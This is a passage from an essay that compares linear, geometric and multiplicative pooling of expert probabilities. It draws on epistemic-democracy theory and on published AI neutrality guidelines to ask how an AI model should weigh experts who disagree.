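Geometric pooling doesn't have this protection. Suppose two specialists both give the treatment a 0.5 chance of working. One thinks that if it fails, it is probably useless (0.45) rather than harmful (0.05), and the other thinks the reverse. If someone asks only whether the treatment works, all three rules give 0.5. If the question lists useless and harmful as separate outcomes, the average stays at 0.5, but geometric pooling raises the probability that the treatment works to 0.625, and multiplication with a uniform calibrating function raises it to 0.85. A company could therefore raise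 the reported chance of success by asking a more detailed question.

The higher figure may still be correct, though. If the specialists have separate evidence, one has reason to doubt that the treatment is harmful and the other has reason to doubt that it is useless. Their combined evidence makes both kinds of failure less likely, so success is more likely than either of them thought. An average can't reflect this because it leaves out the specialists' beliefs about how the treatment might fail.

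Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, give a stranger example of how an extra question can provide useful information. Someone wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, so he asks two political scientists he has never met. He also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first gives New Jersey a probability of 0.85 and rules this out. The second gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. It would have been sensible to weight the two equally before the extra question, but the second should now probably get no weight, although Kyburg and Pittarelli concede that believers in extraterrestrials may be good at keeping track of them.

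An assistant can use such information and still resist manipulation if it sets the experts' weights before pooling their probabilities and makes the same checks whatever the user asks. For example, it might always check whether an expert accepts well-established facts in the same field. It should avoid reporting a higher chance that a treatment works just because the user also asked about side effects.

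### New evidence before and after pooling

The next axiom concerns learning. Evidence that favours "yes" by 4 to 1 multiplies anyone's odds of "yes" by 4. External Bayesianity requires that when all the experts learn the same evidence, it makes no difference whether they update before pooling or the assistant updates the pool afterwards. If F is the pooling rule and P^L stands for P after updating on evidence L, then

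F(P₁^L, …, Pₙ^L) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)^L.

Averaging violates this axiom because the result depends on whether the experts' credences are updated before or after they are averaged. Suppose two experts have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and a new trial favours "yes" by 4 to 1. If the experts update first, they move to 0.94 and 0.50, and their average is 0.72. If the assistant averages first, it gets 0.50, which the trial raises to 0.80. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 either way.

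Dietrich and List point out that when the result depends on whether evidence arrives before or after the experts report, someone can influence it by choosing when to disclose the evidence. If an assistant averages the experts' credences, a company with a favourable trial would get a higher result by publishing it after the experts have reported (0.80) than before (0.72). An assistant faces the same choice of order whenever it combines an older expert survey with a newer trial, so it should at least check which experts had already seen the trial.

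However, there is a good reason to let the order of averaging and updating matter, because new evidence also shows which expert predicted it better. The expert at 0.8 thought the favourable trial result more likely than the expert at 0.2 did, in a ratio of 0.68 to 0.32. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Howard Raiffa's theorem that either order gives the same result if each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence. With new weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the average of 0.94 and 0.50 is 0.80. On this view, the mistake was to keep the weights equal after one expert had predicted the result better.

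Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, uses the example of a disease outbreak. Alice gives 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, and Bob is certain of a severe one. When both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Their new opinions alone give no reason to prefer either expert, but their earlier ones show that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely and Bob expected one. Averaging the earlier opinions and then updating gives "severe" a probability of 0.91, while averaging the new ones gives 0.5. Yang therefore requires the two orders to give the same result only when the experts gave the same probability to each possibility that the evidence rules out. Together with some standard assumptions about rational choice, this weaker axiom leads back to linear pooling.

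The objection to external Bayesianity is convincing if the assistant has the experts' earlier forecasts and can adjust the weights. More often it has only their current opinions, so it can't tell which of them had predicted the evidence.

Averaging can also make unrelated questions look related. Suppose one specialist gives two unrelated treatments a 0.8 chance each of working and another gives them 0.2 each. The averages are 0.5 for each treatment, but the average probability that both work is 0.34, not the 0.25 that comes from multiplying the two averages. If the first treatment then proves to work, the pooled probability for the second rises to 0.68. Critics consider this a defect. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, replies with the example of a coin that lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time. One toss doesn't influence the next, yet a first head raises the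 probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it is evidence about the coin. Similarly, the first treatment's success is evidence about which specialist to trust. But readers who see only the two averages may multiply them and underestimate the pooled probability that both treatments work.

### Evidence that only one expert has

Individualwise Bayesianity is the corresponding axiom for evidence that reaches a single expert. It requires the same result whether that expert updates before pooling or the assistant updates the pool afterwards:

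F(P₁, …, Pᵢ^L, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)^L.

The table applies all three rules, with equal weights, to the experts at 0.8 and 0.2 and the evidence that favours "yes" by 4 to 1:

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Both experts update, then pool | Only the expert at 0.8 updates, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

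Multiplication handles private evidence correctly but counts shared evidence twice. Geometric pooling corrects the double counting but gives private evidence too little weight. Averaging handles neither kind correctly, and its result depends on which expert has the private evidence. If the expert at 0.2 had it instead, the average would be 0.65.

Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pooling is the only kind that satisfies individualwise Bayesianity, as long as no expert gives any world a probability of 0. The proof starts with experts who all give every world the same probability, and calls their pooled result P₀. The first specialist's credence of 0.8 is what she would have if she had started at 0.5 and learned private evidence that favours "yes" by 4 to 1. The axiom requires the pool to change as if the whole group had learned that evidence, so its odds must also rise fourfold. Repeating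 this step for each of the five specialists, with a uniform P₀, moves the pool from 0.5 to 0.80, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.99, and then down to 0.91 when the dissenter joins. Any set of credences without zeros can be built up this way, so the result is always P₀ multiplied by all the experts' probabilities.

Dietrich shows that no rule can handle both kinds of evidence. For example, some rules raise each expert's probabilities to a power equal to that expert's weight. If two experts with weights w₁ and w₂ both learn the 4-to-1 evidence, the pooled odds grow by a factor of 4^(w₁ + w₂), which equals 4 only if the weights add up to 1. If only the first expert learns it, the factor is 4^w₁, which equals 4 only if w₁ is 1. The conflict disappears for evidence that only rules some worlds out, because a probability of 0 stays 0 at any positive power. But most evidence about a treatment makes answers more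 or less likely without ruling any out.

Elkin and Pettigrew show how much information geometric pooling can lose. Taj sees a coin land heads in 20 of 100 tosses, and Ursula sees it land heads in 80 of another 200. Pooling their opinions geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 150 tosses, although together they saw 100 in 300. If five specialists had each run a separate trial, pooling their opinions this way with equal weights would be like combining the trials with only a fifth of their patients.

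Averaging can also make an assistant's conclusion depend on reading order if it revises its opinion after each source. If it starts from the first specialist's credence and moves halfway towards each new one, it ends at 0.40 when it reads the dissenter last and at 0.74 when it reads the five in reverse. Moving a smaller fraction of the way each time fixes this for a single question. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider someone whose revised opinion also affects their opinions on other matters. They show that "upco", which multiplies the credences and rescales them, is the only standard rule for which order then makes no difference.

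### When all five specialists say 0.8

Multiplying experts' odds violates unanimity preservation, which looks like the safest of the axioms. If all five specialists say 0.8, the linear and geometric pools are also 0.8, but multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 1,024 to 1, a probability of 0.999.

If the five specialists all started from even odds and read the same trial, the correct combined probability is 0.8, even if they never spoke to one another, because they share one piece of evidence and agree on its strength. If they all started from even odds but each ran a separate trial, it is 0.999, because five trials that each favour "yes" by 4 to 1 together favour it by 1,024 to 1.

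Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case from Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in the dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in it. Averaging the two figures would make the doctor slightly less confident, but a colleague's agreement is normally a reason to be more confident.

The correct answer also depends on where the specialists started. Each specialist's odds already include the odds they began with, so multiplying five opinions counts the starting point five times, and the calibrating function has to remove four of them. If everyone started with the same prior odds, then

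pooled odds = (product of the experts' odds) ÷ (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table shows the result for five specialists with separate evidence:

| Probability they all started from | All five now say 0.8 | They now say 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

In the last row, all five specialists started at 0.9, so a credence of 0.8 means that each must have found evidence against the treatment. In the first row, the dissenter's 0.1 isn't evidence against the treatment, because she started at 0.1. An assistant that multiplies credences without asking where the specialists started could be wrong by almost any amount.

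Real specialists usually share some of their evidence, so neither extreme fits. If their evidence is normally distributed and equally reliable, every pair of errors has correlation ρ, and the specialists started at even odds, the correct rule is to raise each of the n specialists' odds to the power 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] before multiplying. This is the same as multiplying the unadjusted odds when ρ is 0, and the same as equal-weight geometric pooling when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.3, five specialists who each give a probability of 0.8 support a combined probability of 0.96, and the original panel supports 0.75.

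When an assistant can't tell whether the evidence is shared, it should consider how much each possible mistake would worsen its expected score. Reporting 0.999 when the evidence supports 0.8 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, and so does reporting 0.8 when it supports 0.999. The logarithmic score worsens by 0.89 for the overconfident report and 0.22 for the cautious one, which is a reason to stay closer to 0.8 until someone has checked whether the evidence is shared. The assistant should also state in the summary whether there were five trials or one.

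### Does averaging make a summary more accurate?

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not epistemic ones, even if more competent experts get more weight. Procedurally, eventwise independence fits the democratic idea that a group's opinion about an issue should depend only on its members' opinions about that issue. Epistemically, they object that averaging opinions may not properly incorporate the evidence behind them.

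Pettigrew's accuracy argument for linear pooling seems to contradict them. He measures a group credence's accuracy with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. He then assumes that a credence can't be the group's if there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. Finally, he uses a theorem which shows that if the group's credences are not a weighted average of the members' credences, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. If they are a weighted average, there is no such alternative.

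On a single question scored with the Brier score, each specialist expects a report to be more accurate the closer it is to her own credence. All five specialists' credences are closer to 0.8 than to 0.91, so all five expect 0.8 to be more accurate, and the argument rules out the multiplicative result. But it doesn't rule out any number from 0.1 to 0.8, because each is a weighted average of their credences for some choice of weights. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.62 to 0.36, or the reverse.

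More importantly, it relies on what the specialists expect before they learn one another's opinions. Pettigrew gives the example of two historians, Jonathan and Josie, who work in different archives. A controversial theory would be proved if each archive contained a certain document. Each historian finds one of the documents but thinks it very unlikely that the other has found theirs, so both have a low credence in the theory. A summary of their opinions should therefore give the theory a low credence, while a summary of their combined knowledge should give it a high one. Pettigrew says his argument is about summaries of opinions. To summarise the group's knowledge, he would let the members learn one another's credences and update before combining the results.

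The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. Elkin and Pettigrew say the accuracy argument has a "contractualist flavor", because it justifies a group credence by showing that the members have no reason to complain about it. They consider this important when someone represents a group to others, but not when someone forms their own opinion. The argument uses a measure of accuracy to test whether the experts could accept the summary, which is closer to procedural fairness than to expected accuracy.

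Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only if the chance that it works is above 0.9. Five specialists who all say 0.8 would each advise against it. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.8, which supports their advice, but multiplicative pooling gives 0.999, which favors the treatment. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a theorem by Philippe Mongin which implies that, among rules that return a single probability, only linear pooling never overrules unanimous advice of this kind when everyone has the same values. Whether this is an advantage depends on why the specialists agree. If each has run a separate trial, all five would change their advice on seeing the others' results, and following their original advice would deny patients a treatment that almost certainly works.

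Averaging has one accuracy guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's consent. The equal-weight average always gets a better Brier score than the specialists do on average, here by 0.074. But this is a low standard. If the specialists' evidence was separate and they started from even odds, reporting 0.62 instead of 0.91 worsens the expected score by 0.087.

Another result counts against forming one's own opinion by averaging. Suppose a user would adopt either of two experts' credences after hearing only that expert, and their average after hearing both. Elkin and Pettigrew report that no consistent set of probabilities allows this if the user thinks the experts might disagree. After hearing the first expert say 0.8, the user would have to expect the second expert's credence to be 0.8 on average. The same would have to hold for every other credence, and with the experts' roles reversed. This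 is possible only if the experts never differ. Multiplication avoids the problem when the user starts from even odds and the experts have separate evidence, but many other rules don't.

The procedural case for averaging isn't conclusive either. On one natural view, a fair summary departs as little as possible from the experts' own opinions. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that the result depends on how the departure is measured. Minimising the squared differences gives the linear pool, while minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, gives the geometric pool. An assistant could avoid choosing between them by reporting the range from 0.1 to 0.8. If it reports 0.62 instead, it should call this the average of the specialists' credences. Before it writes that the treatment has a 62% chance of working, it needs to find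 out what probabilities the specialists started from and how much of their evidence they share.

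## Arguments from epistemic democracy, and whether they apply to an adviser

Philosophers of democracy have long faced a conflict between fairness and accuracy much like the assistant's. Giving everyone an equal vote seems fair, but some voters know far more than others. Epistemic democrats can't ignore that difference, because they think democracy is justified partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. If they can reconcile equal votes with unequal knowledge, a similar argument might justify an assistant in giving experts equal weight.

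Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, summarizes one of the most discussed attempts. On his view, epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that all qualified points of view can accept and that tends towards correct results. The argument has four steps:

1. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would be as good a way to decide as a vote.
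2. A coin flip isn't as good, so a legitimate procedure must also tend towards correct results.
3. Superior knowledge alone gives nobody authority over anyone else.
4. Some qualified points of view could reject any choice of experts as rulers, so experts may not rule.

That leaves the most accurate procedure that every qualified point of view can accept, which Estlund thinks is public discussion followed by some form of majority vote.

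### Why a coin flip won't do

Choosing laws by coin flip would treat citizens equally, since none of them could change the result. It would also save the cost of campaigns and televised debates. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, also counts coin flips and lots among the ways to uphold political equality. Yet hardly anyone would accept laws chosen this way. Estlund thinks this is because people expect voters' opinions to be at least slightly better than chance.

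Choosing by coin flip may instead seem wrong because a coin flip, unlike a vote, doesn't respond to what people want. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, adds that it leaves out public discussion, in which people learn from one another, form their preferences and help to set the agenda. That can't be the whole explanation, because flipping a coin after such a discussion still seems wrong. But the first explanation is a real alternative to Estlund's, so the coin flip alone doesn't prove that accuracy matters in politics.

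The argument is more convincing for a question of fact. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and then one randomly drawn ballot decides. Every voter has an equal chance of deciding, and the result still depends on what voters think. If an assistant used this method on five specialists who are each right 60% of the time, it would also be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 68.3% for a majority vote if the specialists' errors are independent. A patient who wants to know whether a treatment works should choose the majority, and because all three methods treat the specialists equally, the only reason to do so is accuracy.

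### How accurate a legitimate procedure must be

Estlund models democracy on the jury trial. After a proper trial, a jailer has a duty not to free a convicted prisoner, and vigilantes have a duty not to punish someone the jury acquitted. Within limits, these duties hold even if the jury was wrong, but they wouldn't hold if juries reached their verdicts at random. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, but it doesn't have to be right every time. Estlund hopes discussion will make it do better than chance. He doesn't rely on the Condorcet jury theorem, because voters who share a prejudice can easily do worse than chance.

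Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, argues that this kind of appeal to accuracy undermines itself. Suppose a town's decision to build a bridge depends only on whether the bridge would be stable, and the town engineer can tell. A vote on its stability would be redundant. Peter calls this the authority dilemma: if somebody can recognize the correct decision, accuracy favours letting that person decide, and the town needs some other reason to vote. She thinks Estlund faces the same dilemma, because someone would have to know which decisions are correct to say that democracy tends to reach them.

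That last step is doubtful, because people can test a procedure on past questions whose answers are now known and then use it on questions that nobody can answer yet. Cooke's calibration questions work this way. In a passage that *The Epistemic Justification of Democracy* (Prijić Samaržija 2020) quotes and criticizes, Ivan Mladenović, a defender of Estlund, suggests standards for politics such as avoiding war, famine and economic collapse. People can tell whether a country has had a famine without knowing today's best farm policy.

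### Why superior knowledge isn't authority

Estlund calls the inference from "she knows best" to "she should rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government. Suppose one religion is true and its followers therefore know what the law should be. People of other faiths mistakenly doubt this, but Estlund thinks their doubt is enough to stop the believers from claiming authority over them.

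If everyone had to agree, almost no government would be legitimate. Estlund therefore disqualifies some points of view, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others. Some critics call it elitist to exclude anyone, and he answers that including everyone would let Nazis veto otherwise sensible justifications. Others say that only true views should be able to block a justification. He answers that even if the pope knew God's will directly, it wouldn't follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

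The case against rule by experts depends heavily on who counts as qualified. If a qualified person may reject any panel of experts, perhaps another may reject majority voting because voters seem too ignorant to do better than a coin toss. Estlund replies that refusing consent can be wrong. It would be wrong to reject a jury system that all qualified people can see is reliable, so the system has authority even over people who never agreed to it. But a defender of expert rule could make the same argument for a panel with an excellent public record.

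Cerovac (2021), in *Re-Reading Estlund*, reduces the conflict by distinguishing between making decisions and authorizing them. On this reading, experts can have a special role in working out laws and policies, provided all citizens have an equal say in whether to authorize them.

### What fair discussion and dissent add

In the 2008 paper, Peter judges a decision's legitimacy by whether people reached it through fair discussion, not by its accuracy. She takes her conditions for fair discussion from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who wants public forums for criticism, real responses to it, publicly recognized standards, and "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Under the last condition, no one's claims should get extra credit because that person is rich or powerful, but claims can still get different weights. An assistant could therefore trust a specialist more because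 of her record, though not because of her title.

Dropping accuracy as a standard makes little sense for the treatment, because whether the treatment lowers mortality doesn't depend on how fairly the specialists discussed it. Peter was writing about political decisions, where citizens may not even share the same goals.

Her 2016 paper is more useful here because it accepts that beliefs should aim at accuracy. In its main example, experts, politicians and the public disagree about whether a new minimum wage policy would significantly increase unemployment. They have all studied the evidence, and nobody can show that anyone else has made a mistake. Peter thinks that people who consider one another equally likely to be wrong are then accountable to each other as well as to the truth. Each has a reason to move towards the others' opinions, whether or not that makes her own more accurate. On this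 view, democracy is appropriate for disputes like this one but not for those like the bridge dispute.

The two cases are a good guide to when an assistant should treat experts as equals. The economists in the poll that Koehler used split almost evenly on a similar claim about the minimum wage, but nearly all of them agreed about the carbon tax. However, it is hard to accept that people should change a factual belief regardless of accuracy. A peer's disagreement normally matters because it is evidence of a mistake. If someone knew that moving towards a peer's opinion would make her own less accurate, doing so would be polite but unreasonable. Accuracy alone supports giving equal weight to experts whom nobody can tell apart, so equal weighting doesn't need this argument.

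Anderson (2006) values dissent for a different reason in *The epistemology of democracy*. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she describes democracy as a way for a society to learn by experiment. People know different things about a problem, and free discussion, elections and protests help a society find out how well its policies work. In her case study, community forestry groups in South Asia learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. As Peter explains, Anderson thinks dissent is useful even after a decision because it can reveal that a policy is failing and start the search for a better one.

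Peter objects that Dewey's theory assumes shared goals, which citizens may not have. The objection is weak when everyone wants to know whether a treatment lowers mortality. In such cases, Anderson's account gives an assistant a good reason to decide how much weight a view gets in the estimate separately from how much space it gets in the summary. A dissenter might deserve only 5% of the weight in today's estimate but a quarter of the text, if her argument helps researchers decide which trial to run next.

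Prijić Samaržija defends a hybrid view that political fairness and truth are separate values a democracy must harmonize. She argues that a fair procedure does not guarantee accurate decisions, since it can include people who are badly informed and unwilling to change their minds. In her view, both Estlund and Peter try to derive accuracy from fairness. Cerovac replies that she has misread Estlund, who measures accuracy by standards independent of the procedure and then picks the most accurate of the fair procedures.

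The two approaches could lead an assistant to different reports. Suppose the dissenter's argument is wrong but so persuasive that leaving it out would give readers more accurate beliefs. If every report must first be fair, and fairness includes describing each specialist's view, the assistant can't leave the argument out. On the hybrid view, a large enough gain in accuracy might justify the omission, so developers would have to decide how to weigh accuracy against fairness. Treating fairness as a precondition is easier to follow and to check, and it removes the temptation to hide arguments from readers for their own good.

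### Advice binds nobody

Estlund's case against expert rule concerns the power to command. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, a state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them, and it has authority if its commands can create duties. An assistant's report can't make enforcement permissible or create duties. A user who reads that a treatment has a 36% chance of working can ignore the figure, ask a doctor or try another assistant. In Peter's terms, an adviser claims epistemic authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, not practical authority, which gives them reasons to act.

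Estlund makes the same distinction. He writes that people may form their own opinions about justice using whatever sources and methods they think best, even ones others wouldn't accept. He also imagines consulting a panel of medical experts about a serious condition. If a majority vote after discussion were the most reliable way to find the best treatment, he would rely on it, and he wouldn't much care whether the panel's votes were consistent with one another. Fairness to the experts plays no part in the example. By the same reasoning, a patient could let one outstanding specialist outweigh four others.

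Only half of his argument therefore applies to an assistant. The point about the coin flip applies, and it favours accuracy. The part that protects citizens from rule by experts doesn't apply, because an assistant doesn't rule anyone. A fair procedure also gives voters who lose an election a reason to accept the result, but readers don't need such a reason because they are free to disagree with an assistant's estimate.

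An assistant's estimate can become binding rather than advisory, for example if an insurer automatically refuses to pay for any treatment that the assistant gives less than a 50% chance of working. Patients could then demand a decision procedure that they have reason to accept, including an explanation of how the insurer's system chose and weighted the experts.

### Influence without authority

An assistant that nobody has to obey can still be much more influential than a single human adviser, because it may advise very many people at once. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept that people who write summaries are biased too. But different people's biases are likely to cancel out, whereas a model's biases spread to everyone who uses it. If a thousand doctors each misjudge one expert dispute in ten, but not the same ones, their colleagues can often correct them.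 If they all rely on one assistant with the same error rate, they make the same mistakes, and few colleagues are left to notice.

This is a good reason to want several different assistants, but it doesn't support weighting experts equally, because the errors from equal weights would spread just as widely. On the earlier panel with one outstanding specialist, a simple majority was wrong more than twice as often as the best weighted vote, a difference that matters more as more people rely on the answer.

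Readers also often can't check an assistant's work. Patients have this problem with doctors too, but they can look up a doctor's qualifications or complain to a regulator. Equal weights are easier to check because anyone can check the count of five verdicts, while a hidden weight of 0.575 for one specialist could reflect her record, the developer's preferences or an accident of training. But an assistant can also state the weight and the record behind it. If it can't give a reason for trusting one specialist more, equal weights are safer.

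The third worry is that an assistant's summary can shape public debate. If it leaves out the dissenter, journalists and voters may never ask about her evidence. Lazar and Manuali expect any given summary to help one side more than the other. Democratic theory is most relevant to this problem, because a public that hasn't heard an objection can't use it to correct a mistake. Estlund wants dissent to be legally and socially protected for this reason, and not merely because the dissenter has a right to it. For an assistant, this means including serious dissent and explaining it well, without moving the probability it reports closer to the dissenter's.

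Estlund also warns against copying the rules of an ideal discussion when the real one is already distorted. If one side threatens violence and nobody can prevent it, the other side may need to apply its own pressure to bring the result closer to what a free discussion would have reached. He applies the idea to wealth, which gives some points of view more influence than they deserve. An assistant faces a mild version of this problem when a company has paid for half the studies of its own drug. Treating every study alike would preserve the company's advantage, so the assistant should give the company's studies less weight if they lean in its favor.

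### Fairness to experts, readers and the public

The right weights depend partly on who can demand fairness from an assistant. Experts can demand that it describe their opinions correctly and judge them all by the same standards, but it is harder to see why they could demand equal influence over what a reader believes. Citizens can claim an equal vote because the law will bind them, whereas specialists who disagree about a treatment won't be the ones taking it. The blog post *Estlund on Non-Fairness* (2008) quotes Estlund's objection to calling something unfair whenever it could have been fair but wasn't. The post calls fairness at most "an occasional value" and gives the example of someone who can help only one of two needy strangers and doesn't have to flip a coin to choose.

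Fairness to experts can still reduce accuracy. Suppose specialists at rich universities are right slightly more often than equally experienced colleagues elsewhere. An assistant designed only for accuracy would give their views more weight, but Longino's tempered equality provides a reason not to, since credibility would then depend partly on a university's wealth. The best solution is to look at each specialist's own record, which makes the university less informative. Without such records, the assistant has to choose between fairness and accuracy, and a small gain in accuracy seems a poor reason to discount everyone at a poorer institution.

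Readers can demand an answer to the question they asked. If they ask how many experts hold each view, the assistant should count every expert equally, and if they ask what is true, it should use the weights that make its estimate most accurate. Readers can also demand equal treatment. If two patients ask the same question, the assistant shouldn't weight the experts differently because it has guessed how the patients vote, or because a drug company is paying the developer.

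The public includes people who never use the assistant but are affected by its users' decisions. They benefit from accurate estimates and need mistakes to be noticed. Fairness to them therefore supports weighting experts by accuracy, as long as dissent stays visible and people don't all depend on one assistant. It doesn't support weighting experts equally just because citizens are equals. Even Peter, who defends democracy on procedural grounds, accepts that members of a democracy often differ massively in what they know.

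Some experts also represent groups with an interest in the result. If a patients' group, an insurer and a drug company each nominate specialists to a panel on a treatment, each group can reasonably demand an equal chance to speak. That gives them a claim to space in the summary, especially when it discusses who should pay for the treatment, but not to equal weight in an estimate of whether the treatment lowers mortality.

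### Language models as advisers to assemblies

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) asks whether language models could replace human experts as advisers to a democratic assembly of several hundred members. The members would consult the models, then debate among themselves and vote. Špecián's case is mainly practical. Experts are scarce and expensive, they often explain themselves badly, and few can combine knowledge from several fields. A model answers immediately, in plain language, and members can ask as many follow-up questions as they want. It also has no career to protect, though its developer may have interests of its own. Špecián also expects less groupthink, because each member can ask different questions instead of sitting through the same hearing.

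Špecián worries more about imposed values than about invented facts. An adviser has to choose what to mention and emphasize, so a model's output could be entirely true and still push an assembly towards the values of the company that built the model. Špecián relies on debate to expose such pressure and on voting to cancel out random errors. He also suggests training models under rules that the public has approved, teaching assembly members to question models well, comparing several models, and having models write dissenting opinions.

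Voting cancels errors only if members make different ones, and a shared assistant, like an opinion leader, can lead many members to make the same error. Suppose 101 members would each be right 60% of the time on their own, with independent errors, and all get the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time. If each member has a 50% chance of following it on each question, each member's accuracy rises to 70%, but the majority's falls from about 98% to about 80%.

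If the members were split evenly among five such assistants with independent errors, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Špecián's plan therefore depends on comparing several models, which works less well the more the models have learned from the same text. An assistant that explains the experts' reasons might also help, if it leads members to think about the question instead of copying the answer.

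Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They reviewed projects that used models to summarize public comments, find consensus, stand in for voters or run discussions. In one, GPT-4 wrote statements to represent people's opinions, and 84% of participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect people would be harder to please if the stakes were higher. They object mainly that a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. The losing side in a majority vote can see why it lost, but if a model writes the outcome, the losers can't inspect how it did so and have little reason to accept it.

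They also worry that models summarize common points well but miss rare, important ones, such as the one brilliant idea in a public consultation or a warning from the few people a policy would seriously harm. Their evidence is from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since. The objection about transparency depends less on how capable models are. Developers can partly answer it by combining the experts' opinions in a separate step, under a published rule that anyone could rerun and challenge.

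Lazar and Manuali see a better role for models in the informal public sphere, the everyday discussion in which citizens form opinions and hold officials to account. Models could find, filter, translate and simplify information there. Most questions that people ask an assistant about expert disputes belong to this sphere. Lazar and Manuali didn't think the models of the time were reliable enough, but they expected researchers could train and test models for the job. However, nobody in the informal sphere has to hear a complaint about what an assistant told a million people in private, whereas someone who objects to a biased summary of a public consultation can raise it with the officials in charge.

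Špecián is more willing to let models advise lawmakers, but all three authors leave the final decision to people. They also agree that assistants shouldn't settle conflicts of values. A health committee could therefore read an assistant's estimate of whether the treatment works, how it weighted the five specialists, and why the dissenter disagrees, and then vote on whether to pay for the treatment.

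## What developers, governments and evaluators mean by neutrality

AI developers publish instructions for how their assistants should handle contested questions, and the US government has set rules for the models it buys. Both use words such as "objective", "even-handed" and "neutral", which can mean either fairness to the parties or accuracy about the world. Most of the texts set both as goals and give little guidance on what an assistant should do when the two conflict. Researchers who test models for neutrality have had to be more precise, because they can't calculate a score without a definition.

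### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star", so it is evidence of OpenAI's aims and not of what ChatGPT does.

The section on objectivity separates questions of fact from questions of morality. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally provide context without taking a stance. It should still state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

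Another clause covers topics with several perspectives, which would include most contested empirical questions. The assistant should fairly describe significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support. It should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support."

That clause combines the strongest-case rule, something close to due weight, and a concern for accuracy. These can conflict when a lone dissenter has strong new evidence but few experts accept her view yet. OpenAI doesn't say how to weigh them against each other, or whether "acceptance" means acceptance by specialists, doctors or the public.

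Accuracy clearly takes priority over procedural fairness when the facts are settled. OpenAI tells the assistant to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists, and allows it to explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, as long as it doesn't try to persuade the user. For questions on which qualified experts still disagree, the text has no rule for which aim takes priority. This flexibility may be sensible, since any fixed ratio would be wrong for some disputes, but two careful people could grade the same summary differently as a result.

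The sample conversations in the section don't help much, because none of them is about experts who disagree on a fact. The closest is an answer about taxing the wealthy, which lists more revenue as a benefit and capital flight as a possible drawback. How much capital leaves a country after a tax rise is an empirical question, but the answer leaves out how strong the evidence is and how many economists expect capital flight. In another example, a user demands that the assistant pick a side in an unnamed debate, and the approved answer is to flip an imaginary coin, which wouldn't help a patient who wants to know whether a treatment works.

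OpenAI also uses "fairness" in a different sense, in a clause called "Uphold fairness". It requires the assistant to apply the same standards to everyone, so that an identical proof gets the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Nobody can override this clause in a conversation. The section on objectivity has lower authority, so users can ask for one side's case and businesses can adapt the assistant to their preferred viewpoints. In ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let outside companies' customization add biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions. A drug company's own chatbot might therefore be allowed to favor the company's treatment more than ChatGPT is, though the spec also has a rule against lying.

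These clauses are from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update in December 2025, mostly about teenage users, and another in August 2026, which clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither entry mentions a change to the section on objectivity, but the clarification about premises can still affect summaries of expert disputes. If someone asks why specialists reject a treatment that four out of five of them accept, the assistant has to correct that premise before summarizing their views.

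### Claude's constitution and the White House order

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should act and why. In the January 2026 text, the company asks Claude to be factually accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

The clause about consensus treats disputes of fact and disputes of value alike, although evidence alone can settle only disputes of fact. It also sets no threshold for consensus, so it is unclear whether a 4 to 1 split would count. And it doesn't specify how much space each perspective should get when an assistant includes several.

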